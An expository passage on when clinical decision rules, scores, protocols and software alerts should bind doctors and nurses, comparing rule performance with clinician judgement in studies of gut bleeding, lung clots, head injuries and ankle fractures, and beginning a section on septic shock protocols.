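# Clinical decision rules and the judgement of nurses and doctors: when an algorithm should be allowed to override the clinician

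## What clinical decision rules are and how firmly they can bind a clinician

A clinical decision rule combines a few findings about a patient in a fixed way to estimate a risk or recommend an action. Researchers derive these rules from past cases, and doctors and nurses use them to decide, for example, whether a child with a head injury needs a scan. Written protocols, software warnings and artificial intelligence (AI) serve similar purposes. Clinicians sometimes think the answer from one of these tools is wrong, and hospitals differ over what should happen then. Clinical judgement is a clinician's own estimate or decision, made without a binding rule. A clinician who acts against a tool's output overrides it.

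Suppose a man of 58 comes to an emergency department with black stools, a sign of bleeding in the upper gut. His blood pressure, pulse and blood tests are normal. On the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard points system for such bleeding that runs from 0 to 23, he gets 1 point, for the black stools. US and international guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. His nurse wants to keep him because his wife has mentioned that he takes a blood thinner, which can make a bleed much worse, and because he looks greyer to the nurse than he did an hour ago. The score includes neither. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), a statistical study of emergency doctors' decisions, points out that the hospital's record may also omit a patient's use of blood thinners.

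The score could still be right. Most people who score that low come to no harm at home, and a hospital that admitted everyone who worried a nurse would run out of beds. The nurse cannot admit the man herself, but she can tell the doctor. What the doctor can do next depends on how the hospital has set up the score.

### Rules, scores, protocols, alerts and learned models

Most clinical decision rules are less binding than their name suggests. In *The Nitty-Gritty of Clinical Decision Rules*, a commentary for emergency doctors, Carmelli, Grock and colleagues (2018) call "rule" a misnomer because the tools should supplement judgement and are not absolute. They also distinguish two-way rules, which give advice whatever the result, from one-way rules, which give advice for one result only. One widely used two-way rule for children's head injuries recommends a CT scan if the result is positive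 and no scan if it is negative. PERC, a checklist for a blood clot in the lung, is a one-way rule for patients whose chance of a clot is already below 15%. If every item is clear, the chance drops below 2% and the doctor can stop looking. If any item is not clear, PERC recommends nothing. Everyone over 50 fails it, so a doctor who tests every older patient with chest pain "because of PERC" is misreading it.

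Some rules include the clinician's own judgement. The Wells score, another tool for lung clots, has an item for whether the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis. Someone also has to decide whether the patient resembles the people in the study behind the rule. For example, the Centor score for sore throats covers only the first three days of illness, so a doctor who sets it aside on day four is not really overriding it, though a computer might well record that as an override.

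A score adds up points, and someone then picks the threshold at which to act. An early warning score does this with vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, to show that a hospital patient may be getting worse. A protocol is a written sequence of "if this, do that" steps that staff or a computer follow to treat a patient. A decision support system is software that gives a clinician a score, warning or recommendation about a particular patient, often as an alert the clinician did not ask for. Clinicians routinely disagree with alerts. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where nurses completed 503 checks of their own after automatic alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and only 40 were positive. That figure alone does not show whether the nurses or the alerts were right,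 because designers make such alerts oversensitive on purpose.

An alert may come from a few lines of hand-written logic or from a model fitted to thousands of past records. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a 2025 expert meeting, Angus, Khera and colleagues note that "AI" has covered both for decades, and that the newer systems range from image readers to "agentic" software that makes decisions autonomously. US regulators had by then cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for medical imaging. Decisions about overriding are harder to reason about with learned models. The nurse can see that the Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves out blood thinners, but when a model has several hundred inputs, she may not know whether it already accounts for the drug, and so whether her objection adds anything.

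### What doctors may do and what nurses may do

Nurses act on doctors' orders or on a standing protocol, which lets them begin a treatment before any doctor has ordered it for that patient. *A-0457* (2013), the US Medicare agency's guidance for hospital inspectors, sets the conditions for using these protocols. The hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve each protocol, and the text must specify the criteria for a nurse to start it. Hospitals may not use a protocol to push nurses into decisions beyond what their licence allows.

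The same guidance gives doctors far more discretion. They must be able to change, cancel or refuse to sign a protocol order that a particular patient did not need, and they may ignore a menu of suggested orders and write their own. Payment rules also favour the doctor's judgement. The American Medical Association's fact sheet *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) warns that Medicare may refuse to pay for a service under a standing order if no doctor has evaluated the patient.

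Orders for drugs given by drip can bind a nurse tightly. According to the *Medication Titration Survey Poster*, which invited critical care nurses to take a survey, a doctor could once set a goal, such as keeping systolic blood pressure above 90, and the nurse would adjust the drug to reach it. The order now has to specify the steps as well. In an example from *Medication Administration*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, the nurse starts a drug at 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and raises it by 5 every 5 minutes until the patient reaches the target, up to a maximum of 60. An order may give ranges instead of single numbers, unless the hospital or the state forbids it, which can leave the nurse some choice. But under the example order, a nurse who sees the patient's blood pressure collapsing and wants to raise the dose by 15 at once needs a new order.

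Protocols can restrain nurses, but a protocol that takes discretion away from a doctor can also give a nurse authority she did not have. Haji Assa, Alharthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Nurses' Experiences of Autonomy in Intensive Care Units*, interviewed 14 nurses at three Saudi hospitals. Several defined autonomy as deciding without a doctor, but gave examples that relied on a protocol: starting an insulin infusion for high blood sugar, or giving a diuretic to a patient with fluid on the lungs and informing the doctor afterwards. Fourteen volunteers cannot represent nurses everywhere, but protocols can extend nurses' authority beyond these hospitals too.

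### Degrees of authority

Suppose the doctor agrees with the nurse and wants to keep the bleeding man in hospital. The table shows the obstacles the doctor would face as the hospital gives the score more authority.

| Degree of authority | What the software does with his score of 1 | What the doctor must do to keep him |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows "low risk" next to his name | Order the admission as usual |
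| Default | Ticks the discharge order in advance | Untick it |
| Soft stop | Shows a warning when the doctor orders admission | Dismiss the warning |
| Required reason | Shows the warning with a box to fill in | Give a reason |
| Second person's approval | Holds the admission order | Get a senior colleague to release it |
| Hard stop | Rejects the admission order | Find a way round the system, or get the rule changed |
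| Action before any clinician looks | Sends him discharge instructions as soon as his blood results arrive | Notice, and call him back |

A soft stop is usually a warning that the clinician can dismiss, with or without giving a reason. A hard stop is usually a block that the clinician cannot pass alone, or cannot pass at all, but definitions vary. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* uses "hard stop" only for prompts that block an order altogether. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* also includes blocks that lift once the user has consulted a pharmacist or specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that the prescriber must respond to before continuing, even if only with a click. A hospital that reports good results from "hard stops"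 could have installed any of these.

Some hospitals go further and remove the option. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a review, includes three studies in which an order or test, such as a laboratory test, was removed from the ordering system or the clinician's list. Testing and spending fell, which is almost inevitable when clinicians can't order the test, but this doesn't show whether any patient needed it. Software that screens autonomously for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, is at the far end of the scale. Angus and colleagues list it among existing clinical tools.

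A tool's influence on clinicians doesn't always match how firmly it is designed to bind them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease and came with the order already ticked. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, and when they accepted the ticked order, they signed it only about a third of the time. Their most common reasons for overriding were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The study treats these as evidence that they had read the advice and had sound grounds to wait. That is plausible for many of them, but a hurried doctor would also pick "will review chart" to close the window. The alert may also have had too much influence in one case, where a patient wrote in to ask why the medication list contained losartan, a drug the patient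 had never taken. The doctor replied that it looked like a misunderstanding and that the order had come from the last visit.

Lazy dismissal is rejecting a tool's output without considering it, because that takes the least effort. Lazy compliance is following the output without checking whether it fits the patient, for the same reason. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own information points the other way. Suppose a doctor follows a tool and sends home a man who takes a blood thinner. This is lazy compliance if the doctor never asked about the drug, and automation bias if the doctor knew about it and sent him home anyway. Making overrides more laborious should reduce lazy dismissal, but it also makes compliance the easier option.

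### Sensitivity, specificity and missed cases

Whether an override is wise depends on how often the rule is wrong and in which direction. For example, a rule might sort 1,000 patients with signs of bleeding, 200 of whom have a serious bleed, as follows.

| | Rule: keep in hospital | Rule: send home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bleed | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No serious bleed | 90 | 710 | 800 |
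| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the rule flags, here 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of well patients it clears, here 710 of 800, or about 89%. The 10 seriously ill patients the rule would send home are missed cases, and the 90 well patients it would keep unnecessarily are false alarms. Overall, the rule is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients.

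That last figure, accuracy, counts a patient wrongly sent home the same as one wrongly admitted. *Auditing for Human Expertise* looked at 3,617 patients with gut bleeding at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. About 42% needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back. Doctors admitted 86% of all the patients. Their sensitivity was 99% and their specificity 24%, and their decisions were accurate for 55% of patients. A rule that admitted only patients who scored above 7 would have been accurate for 79%, but its sensitivity was 73%. Out of every 1,000 such patients, it would have sent home about 113 who went on to have one of those bad outcomes, against about 4 for the doctors. Its higher accuracy is therefore not a good enough reason to let it decide who is admitted.

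The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the doctors, because a night under observation that prevented a complication is counted as unnecessary in the data. The study includes the caveat that it does not address decisions that change the outcome.

### The arithmetic of overriding

When a decision has only two options, overriding the rule is right exactly when the rule is wrong. Each correct override adds one correct decision, and each mistaken override removes one. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases overridden.

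A rule might be right for 900 of 1,000 patients. If a clinician overrides it 100 times and is right in 40 of those cases, the overrides correct 40 errors but introduce 60, so the number of correct decisions falls to 880. A second clinician who overrides it only 40 times and is right in 30 raises the number to 920, by correcting 30 errors and introducing 10.

The second clinician need not be better than the rule, or even nearly as good. Suppose she would decide differently from the rule in 160 cases, and would be right in 30 of them. If she followed her own opinion every time, the total would be 900 plus 30 minus 130, which is 800, well below what the rule achieves by itself. If she can tell which 40 of her 160 disagreements are the solid ones, and those include the 30, she brings it to 920. So a study that finds doctors less accurate than a formula on average has not shown that they should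 lose the power to override it. What counts is how well they pick their moments. (With more than two options, such as drug doses, the sum changes, because the clinician and the rule can both be wrong.)

People often choose badly when to override an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, cites an experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. It also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Courts differ from hospitals, but both results are what one would expect if people differ in how well they choose when to override.

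Counting right and wrong decisions treats all errors as equal, which in medicine they seldom are. Let *q* be the chance that the clinician is right and the rule wrong. The clinician should override when

*q* × (harm of following a wrong rule) > (1 − *q*) × (harm of a wrong override).

For the man with the black stools, wrongly following the rule means a serious bleed at home, while wrongly overriding it means a needless night in hospital. If the bleed is 20 times as bad as the needless night, the doctor should keep him whenever *q* is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The nurse's concern can therefore justify keeping him even if she is usually wrong, as long as she is right more often than that. If the rule instead recommends admission and the doctor wants to send the patient home, the harms are reversed, and the doctor should override only when at least 95% sure. A hospital could reasonably make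 it easy to override the same score to admit a patient but hard to override it to send one home.

The difficulty is then how to weigh missed cases against needless stays. In the bleeding study, admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have spared roughly 50 needless stays per 1,000 patients compared with the doctors' own decisions, but would have sent home about 4 more people who came to harm. On those rounded figures, the doctors did better if a missed case is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless stay; otherwise the score did. How much worse a missed case is cannot be calculated from the data, and it may change from day to day, because a needless stay does more harm when other patients are waiting for the bed. The clinician also has only an estimate of *q*, which overconfident people will set too high.

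### The broken leg

The classic argument for allowing overrides comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction began a long run of studies in which simple formulas often outperformed experts. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a certain professor will very likely go to the cinema tonight. The professor then breaks a leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, because the injury rules out the trip but is too rare to have figured in the past cases the formula was based on.

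The broken-leg example is persuasive because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and no one doubts that a broken leg would stop someone going to the cinema. The bleeding man's blood thinner is a weaker example. It can be checked too, but it is common, and if it matters as much as the nurse thinks, the better remedy may be to record it for every patient and add it to the score. His grey look is even less like a broken leg. Recognising it may be tacit expertise, a skill in recognising situations that a person cannot fully put into words or data fields, but the lighting may also have made him look grey.

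In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so that their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. This happens because every patient has something unusual about them and a needless admission is rarely recognised as a mistake. If the patient stays overnight and does well, the nurse's worry looks like good care. Exceptions can also reflect prejudice. *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which age, employment, marital status and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

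Even so, some of the exceptions that doctors see are real. *Auditing for Human Expertise* tested this by pairing patients who were identical on all nine of the facts that go into the Glasgow-Blatchford score and swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had been using only those nine facts, a swap should have helped about as often as it hurt. Among 1,000 pairs, it made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. In the rest it changed nothing, as when doctors had admitted both patients. The doctors could therefore sometimes tell apart patients whom no formula built on those nine facts could distinguish, although their decisions overall were no more accurate than a simple cut-off on the score.

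Finding out which patients the doctors can help with is harder. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of these patients by the same nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, too few to judge the doctors group by group. So they merged patients whom a family of simple formulas could not usefully tell apart, which left seven groups. A hospital could then decide for each group whether to ask for the doctor's opinion or rely on the score.

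## Rules for ordering scans and tests compared with doctors' own judgement

Psychologists were testing whether formulas predict better than experts long before emergency doctors had rules for ordering scans. They wanted to know whether information that had already been collected is best combined by an expert's judgement or by a formula that adds it up the same way every time. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, reports that he went through the studies available for his 1954 book and concluded that they strongly favoured the formulas.

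*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In about half of the studies, neither was much better. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the share of studies favouring experts even lower, at no more than 5%. When a formula and an expert do equally well, the formula has an advantage if it saves the expert's time, but this matters less in an emergency department, where a doctor has to see the patient anyway.

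### The argument from consistency

Part of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency alone. Goldberg (1970) showed this in *Man versus Model of Man*, using ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses in the fitting, so each formula was only a copy of that psychologist's judgement.

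The formulas that copied the psychologists did slightly better than the psychologists themselves. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the true diagnosis and 1 means a perfect match, the typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. Goldberg's explanation is that a bored or tired psychologist will rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula will always rate it the same way.

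He also worked out when a copy should win:

copy's advantage = *G* × *Rₑ* × (1 − *Rₛ*) − *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

Here *Rₛ* is how closely the copy matches the psychologist's ratings, and *Rₑ* is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. *G* is how closely the copy agrees with that best sum. *C* measures the insight in the part of the psychologist's ratings that the copy leaves out. The expression before the minus sign is the gain from discarding the psychologist's departures from the copy, and the expression after it is the insight lost with them. For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

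The result went the other way in one of the seven groups of patients. There, the psychologists' departures from their formulas contained useful information (*C* was 0.19), and the psychologists beat their copies by 0.20 to 0.13. Averaging also worked at least as well as copying. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average scored 0.35 and a formula copied from it scored 0.33, because one psychologist's inconsistency has little effect on an average of 29. A hospital could therefore get some consistency by asking more doctors, though this would rarely be possible in the middle of the night.

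Formulas that did not copy anyone's judgement did better still. One that added three of the MMPI scores and subtracted two others achieved 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists achieved 0.39. Robyn Dawes's article *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that such crude formulas, even with equal weights, generally beat intuition when both the clues and the outcome are numbers. Goldberg thought that experts should look for new clues and better ways of combining them, and leave the combining to a formula wherever the outcomes are known.

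But these psychologists never met the patients and had only the 11 numbers used in the formula, whereas a doctor deciding whether to order a scan can ask the patient another question.

### The PERC rule item by item

Suppose a woman of 34 comes to an emergency department with a sharp pain in her chest when she breathes in. The doctor thinks she has strained a muscle, but a clot in the lung can cause the same pain and can kill. Under PERC, the checklist for ruling out such a clot, the doctor can stop looking if all eight of these statements are true:

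- She is under 50.
- Her pulse is below 100.
- Her blood oxygen is at least 95% without extra oxygen.
- She has not coughed up blood.
- She is not taking oestrogen, for example in a contraceptive pill.
- She has never had a clot in a leg or lung.
- She has not had surgery or a serious injury in the past four weeks.
- Neither leg is more swollen than the other.

A patient whose pulse is 104, perhaps because she is frightened, fails the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC). PERC does not require further tests when a patient fails, but the doctor will probably order a blood test and, if the result is raised, a CT scan. The checklist gives a pulse of 104 the same weight as a previous clot, which doctors would not do when estimating risk. It misses few clots because failing any one of the eight criteria means failing overall, but many healthy people fail too.

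*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared a rule with doctors' judgement of the same patients. The largest included 8,138 people with a suspected lung clot, of whom 7% had one. Doctors were counted as clearing a patient if they put the chance of a clot below 15%. Their sensitivity was 71% and their specificity 69%, against 96% and 25% for the PERC rule. Per 1,000 patients, doctors would wrongly clear about 20 people with a clot and PERC about 3, but doctors would fail to clear about 290 people without a clot and PERC about 700.

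| | Patients cleared | Clots among them | Patients not cleared | Clots among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's estimate below 15% | 670 | 20 | 330 | 49 |
| PERC | 240 | 3 | 760 | 66 |

Following PERC would mean testing about 430 more people to find 17 more clots, or about 25 more people per extra clot. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed clots are and how much harm the tests do. Finding more clots by testing more people does not show that PERC is better than doctors at telling who has a clot.

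A rule can find more clots than a doctor in two ways. It may rank patients better, giving those with a clot higher risks than those without, and so find more clots with the same number of tests. Or it may only set a lower threshold for testing, and find more clots by testing more people. The doctors in this study would also have missed fewer clots, and cleared fewer patients, if the researchers had counted patients as cleared only when the doctor put the risk below 5%. Few doctors would send someone home untested with a 14% chance of a clot.

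Changing the cut-off of a single score alters its results just as much. In another of the 31 studies, the Wells score found 95% of lung clots and cleared 17% of patients at its lower cut-off, and found 83% and cleared 36% at its higher one. The doctors found 86% and cleared 34%, so they look worse at finding clots than the score at its lower cut-off, but about equal to the score at its higher one.

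PERC's results also depend on how common clots are among the patients tested. In a study where 30% of the patients had a clot, 5.4% of those who passed PERC had one, compared with 1.3% in the larger study. Using PERC safely therefore requires a doctor to judge first that a clot is unlikely, although these studies treat that judgement as an alternative to the rule.

### Doctors and rules on the same patients

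Across the 31 studies, Sanders and colleagues made 46 comparisons covering 25 rules and 13 conditions, from sore throats to broken ankles. For each comparison, they looked at how many patients the rule and the doctors each cleared, and what share of those patients turned out to have the condition. The table sorts the comparisons by both measures.

| Share of cleared patients who had the disease | Rule cleared more patients | About the same | Rule cleared fewer | Total |
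|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower with the rule | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| About the same | 9 | 17 | 10 | 36 |
| Higher with the rule | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

No rule both missed fewer cases than the doctors and spared more patients from tests. One rule, the revised Geneva score for lung clots, did worse than the doctors on both counts. The best evidence for rules here comes from the nine comparisons in which the rule cleared more patients with about the same share of misses. Several of these concern clots in the leg, but in other studies of leg clots the rule missed more than the doctors did.

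"About the same" can hide a real difference between rules and doctors, because many of the studies included few people who were actually ill. A rule for active tuberculosis found all 11 cases in its study and the doctors found 7, but with so few cases the difference could be chance, and the review counts the share of misses as similar. One ankle study had 18 patients and 3 fractures.

A few differences between doctors and rules are too large to be explained by different cut-offs. Among 405 outpatients with a suspected leg clot, the doctors' sensitivity was 76% and their specificity 89%, compared with 62% and 72% for the Wells score for leg clots. Changing the cut-off raises one measure but lowers the other, so the doctors' higher figures on both show that they were better at telling which patients had clots.

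Researchers seldom compare decision aids with doctors' unaided judgement. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, reviewed every research article in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015. They found 131 prospective studies of decision aids, including single blood tests and scans as well as formal rules. Only 15 of the 131 made the comparison, and among studies of formal rules, only 6 of 41 did. They found six more comparisons in other publications, and the aid was superior in 2 of the 21 comparisons in total.

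ACEP Now (2018), a magazine for emergency doctors, reported that two aids did better than doctors: a neural network for patients with chest pain and the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which helps doctors decide whose neck to scan after an injury. It reported that six aids did clearly worse than doctors, but cautioned that the untested aids are not necessarily as bad.

Even the C-spine rule outperformed doctors partly by setting a lower threshold for scanning. In the polemic *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, the emergency doctor Morgenstern (2023) gives the rule's sensitivity as 100% and its specificity as 44%. The doctors' figures were 92% and 54%, counting patients as cleared if the doctor put their risk below 5%. Morgenstern concedes that the rule also ranked patients by risk somewhat better than the doctors did. Most people would accept many needless neck scans to avoid missing one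 broken neck, so on these figures the rule is the safer choice.

### Children's head injuries

Babl and colleagues (2018) compared doctors' actual decisions to scan with what three rules would have recommended for 18,913 children with head injuries at ten children's emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand. The comparison was more than twice as large as any in the 2015 review. According to *Clinical judgement in pediatric head injury (Babl 2018)*, a summary on the emergency medicine blog First10EM, the doctors scanned 8.3% of the children at the first visit, including 158 of the 160 who had an important brain injury. Neither of the other two needed surgery or came to any harm. The doctors' sensitivity was therefore 98.8%, and their specificity was 92.4%.

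The PECARN rule was as sensitive as the doctors but much less specific. CATCH would have missed one child who needed brain surgery, and CHALICE would have missed two. According to Morgenstern, these two rules would also have doubled or tripled the number of scans. A hospital that forced its doctors to follow either one would have harmed some children by missing their injuries and others by giving them extra scans.

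The doctors had some help from a form they filled in before deciding on a scan, which covered every finding the three rules use. They also knew that researchers were watching, and the rules were already well known, so some doctors may have been applying them without saying so. The definition of an important injury favoured the doctors too, because a child could meet it by staying more than two nights in hospital with an injury visible on a scan, but a child who was never scanned could not qualify that way. Only 24 of the 18,913 children needed surgery, so a policy of scanning nobody would have been right about surgery 99.9% of the time.

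PECARN's low specificity matters only if doctors scan every child who tests positive. First10EM treats all three rules as one-way, meaning they can justify skipping a scan but not ordering one. Used this way, PECARN would have done little harm in these hospitals. If the ordering system had required a scan after every positive result, it would have exposed thousands of healthy children to radiation.

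### Why psychology and medicine reached different answers

The doctors in these studies had information that the rules lacked, and Morgenstern argues that most rules are therefore bound to perform worse than doctors' judgement. Researchers usually develop a rule by asking experienced doctors which findings matter, then using statistics to discard most of them. The finished rule uses only some of the findings that doctors were already considering, and Morgenstern doubts that it can often outperform judgement based on all of them.

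Goldberg's experiment is a direct counterexample, because his formulas were only simplified copies of psychologists' judgement and they beat the psychologists. (Morgenstern accepts that a rule could win by weighing the findings better or by reminding doctors of all of them.) The dispute is over whether the part of a clinician's judgement that a rule leaves out is mostly insight or mostly noise. For psychologists reading 11 numbers, it was mostly noise. A doctor at the bedside can see that a child is unusually drowsy, and learn from the mother that he fell from a greater height than the ambulance crew wrote down. Doctors in the gut-bleeding study evidently had extra information of this kind too. So it is reasonable to expect doctors to do as well as short rules more often than Goldberg's psychologists did as well as his formulas, but less reasonable to expect this against a formula with access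 to everything in the record.

The two literatures also measure success differently. Goldberg measured how well the ratings ranked patients, so the choice of cutoff between psychotic and neurotic did not affect the result. The medical studies mostly compare yes-or-no decisions, which depend on both the ranking and the cutoff. A rule and a doctor may therefore perform equally well in these studies even if one of them ranks patients better.

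The medical studies have biases that could favour either the rule or the doctors. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. In many, the researchers worked out the rule's answer afterwards from the records, possibly knowing by then who had the disease, which would favour the rule. But in 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors recorded their findings in a structured way, often including the findings that the rule used. That probably made them more accurate than usual, because a doctor who has recorded pulse, leg swelling and recent surgery has already done part of what using a rule involves.

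The Ottawa ankle rules call for an X-ray if it hurts when the doctor presses on certain points of bone, or if the patient cannot take four steps. In one study of 647 adults, the doctors and the rules each found 98% of the fractures, but the doctors would have X-rayed only 38% of the patients and the rules 76%. The doctors' figure may be lower than it would be in practice, because every patient in that study was going to get an X-ray anyway, so a doctor who wrote "no X-ray needed" risked nothing. In a French trial where doctors had to act on their decisions, those without the rules X-rayed 99% of their patients.

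The 38% and 99% figures come from different doctors in different hospitals, so the gap between them can't be attributed entirely to the difference between giving an opinion and being responsible for it. But the gap is so large that this difference probably explains much of it. A doctor may think an ankle is only sprained and order the X-ray anyway, because the patient expects one or because a missed fracture could lead to a complaint. Studies that ask doctors for their opinion will then make judgement look better than the care patients get.

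### Testing the wrong patients

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the doctor Ziad Obermeyer found that emergency doctors both overtest and undertest for heart attacks. If doctors differed from a good formula only in the level of risk at which they ordered a test, they would make just one of these errors. The researchers trained a model on patients' records to predict the risk of a heart attack, then looked at what happened to tested and untested patients. Doctors tested many patients whom the model put at low risk, and those patients gained nothing from it. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested, and a number of these went on to have serious heart problems or die.

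A doctor might have had a good reason not to test a high-risk patient, such as frailty that was missing from the record. To check for this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared shifts that test more with shifts that test less, since patients do not choose their shift. They confirmed both the over-testing and the under-testing. They suggest that doctors think about risk too simply and give too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms, especially chest pain.

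Defenders of judgement will find this harder to explain away than anything in the 46 comparisons. Telling these doctors to be more careful would produce more tests, many for the wrong people, and telling them to save money would leave more heart attacks undiagnosed. They needed help choosing whom to test. But a model built from thousands of records is a very different tool from an eight-item checklist, so we can infer little from its success about whether PERC or the Ottawa rules should be binding.

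### What happened when doctors were given rules

Accuracy studies cannot show whether a rule is useful, because in practice doctors combine it with their own judgement. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, found 27 randomised trials comparing care with and without a rule, several of which showed benefits.

| Condition | What happened with a rule |
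|---|---|
| Sore throat | 14% fewer antibiotic prescriptions across five trials |
| Possible heart attack | More patients safely discharged within six hours in one trial; fewer admitted in another, with no difference in deaths or heart attacks after a year |
| Suspected lung clot | 34% of patients avoided a lung scan in one trial, with no significant difference in later clots |
| Suspected appendicitis | About a third fewer unnecessary operations across five trials, though chance could explain the difference |
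| Fever in children | No improvement in care in three trials |

Doctors cannot be blinded to whether they are using a rule, and most of the trials had other weaknesses. Only three had patients' health as their main outcome. In one, a trial of a sore throat score, symptoms typically cleared up in four days instead of five. The other trials mostly measured tests, prescriptions and hours in hospital. Reducing these benefits patients too, but only if it harms nobody.

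A rule's effect on testing seems to depend on how much doctors were testing before. In the French ankle trial, doctors who had the Ottawa rules ordered X-rays for about three-quarters of their patients, while doctors without the rules ordered them for nearly all. Three fractures were found later in patients who had not been X-rayed, all in hospitals using the rules, and there may have been more because the researchers did not actively follow patients up. After a US hospital introduced PECARN, the share of children with head injuries who were scanned fell from 21% to 15%. In an Italian study, the share went from 7.3% to 8.4%, a difference that could be chance. A rule apparently moves doctors towards its own rate of testing, which helps where they were testing far too much but may do harm where they already ordered few tests.

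Morgenstern's main example of a harmful rule is the Canadian CT Head Rule, which its designers hoped would reduce scanning. In a trial at 12 emergency departments, the share of patients scanned rose from 63% to 76% in departments that adopted the rule and from 68% to 74% in those that did not. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the trial shows that the rule failed to reduce scanning there but is only weak evidence that it increased scanning.

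The Canadian C-Spine Rule did better. In its own trial, doctors who had the rule ordered significantly fewer neck scans and missed no injuries. Some of the benefit of a successful rule may come from protecting doctors against blame, since a doctor who already believes that a neck is fine can point to the rule if anyone asks why there was no scan. Morgenstern suspects that almost any formal programme offering legal protection could have reduced scanning at the US hospital that adopted PECARN. If so, the doctors there needed protection more than information, and a rule they were free to ignore would have protected them just as well.

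In 19 of the 27 trials, including the French ankle trial and the C-spine trial, doctors could override the rule. In seven, staff had to follow it. Two of the seven were Argentine trials of a pneumonia score, in which patients received fewer antibiotics and did no worse. In two others, the rule was binding in one direction only. Patients who failed it went straight to X-ray, while those who passed it still saw a doctor who could order one. This saved no significant time with the Ottawa ankle rules. With a rule for children's injured arms and legs, it shortened the visit but led to more X-rays. None of the 27 trials compared binding and optional versions of the same rule, so they do not establish whether removing the override would have made the successful rules work better or worse.

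## Treating septic shock by protocol

Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of patients with septic shock to treatment by a strict protocol or by doctors' own judgement, and governments have made parts of the treatment compulsory. Septic shock is sepsis in which the body's reaction to an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low, so that too little oxygen reaches the organs and they begin to fail. Between about a fifth and a half of the patients in the main trials died.

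Doctors treat septic shock with antibiotics, fluid through a drip, and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Few people dispute these treatments, but there is disagreement about how much fluid to give, which measurements should guide treatment, and whether the doctor at the bedside may depart from the protocol.

### Early goal-directed therapy

In the 1990s more than half of the patients with severe sepsis or septic shock at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit were dying. Emanuel Rivers, an emergency doctor there, and his colleagues designed a protocol for the first six hours, which they called early goal-directed therapy. It required a catheter in a large vein near the heart. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018) sets out the steps:

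| Measurement | What it indicates | Target | Action if off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the large vein | Roughly how full the circulation is | 8 to 12 mmHg | Give 500 ml of fluid every 30 minutes until the pressure reaches the target |
| Average pressure in the arteries | Whether there is enough pressure to push blood through the organs | 65 to 90 mmHg | Give a vasopressor if it is low, or a drug that widens the vessels if it is high |
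| Oxygen in the blood returning to the heart | How much oxygen the tissues have left unused | At least 70% | Transfuse red cells until they make up 30% of the blood; if oxygen is still low, give dobutamine, which makes the heart pump harder |

The oxygen target was the distinctive part of the protocol. When blood returns to the heart with little oxygen left, the tissues are probably not getting enough, and this can happen before blood pressure falls.

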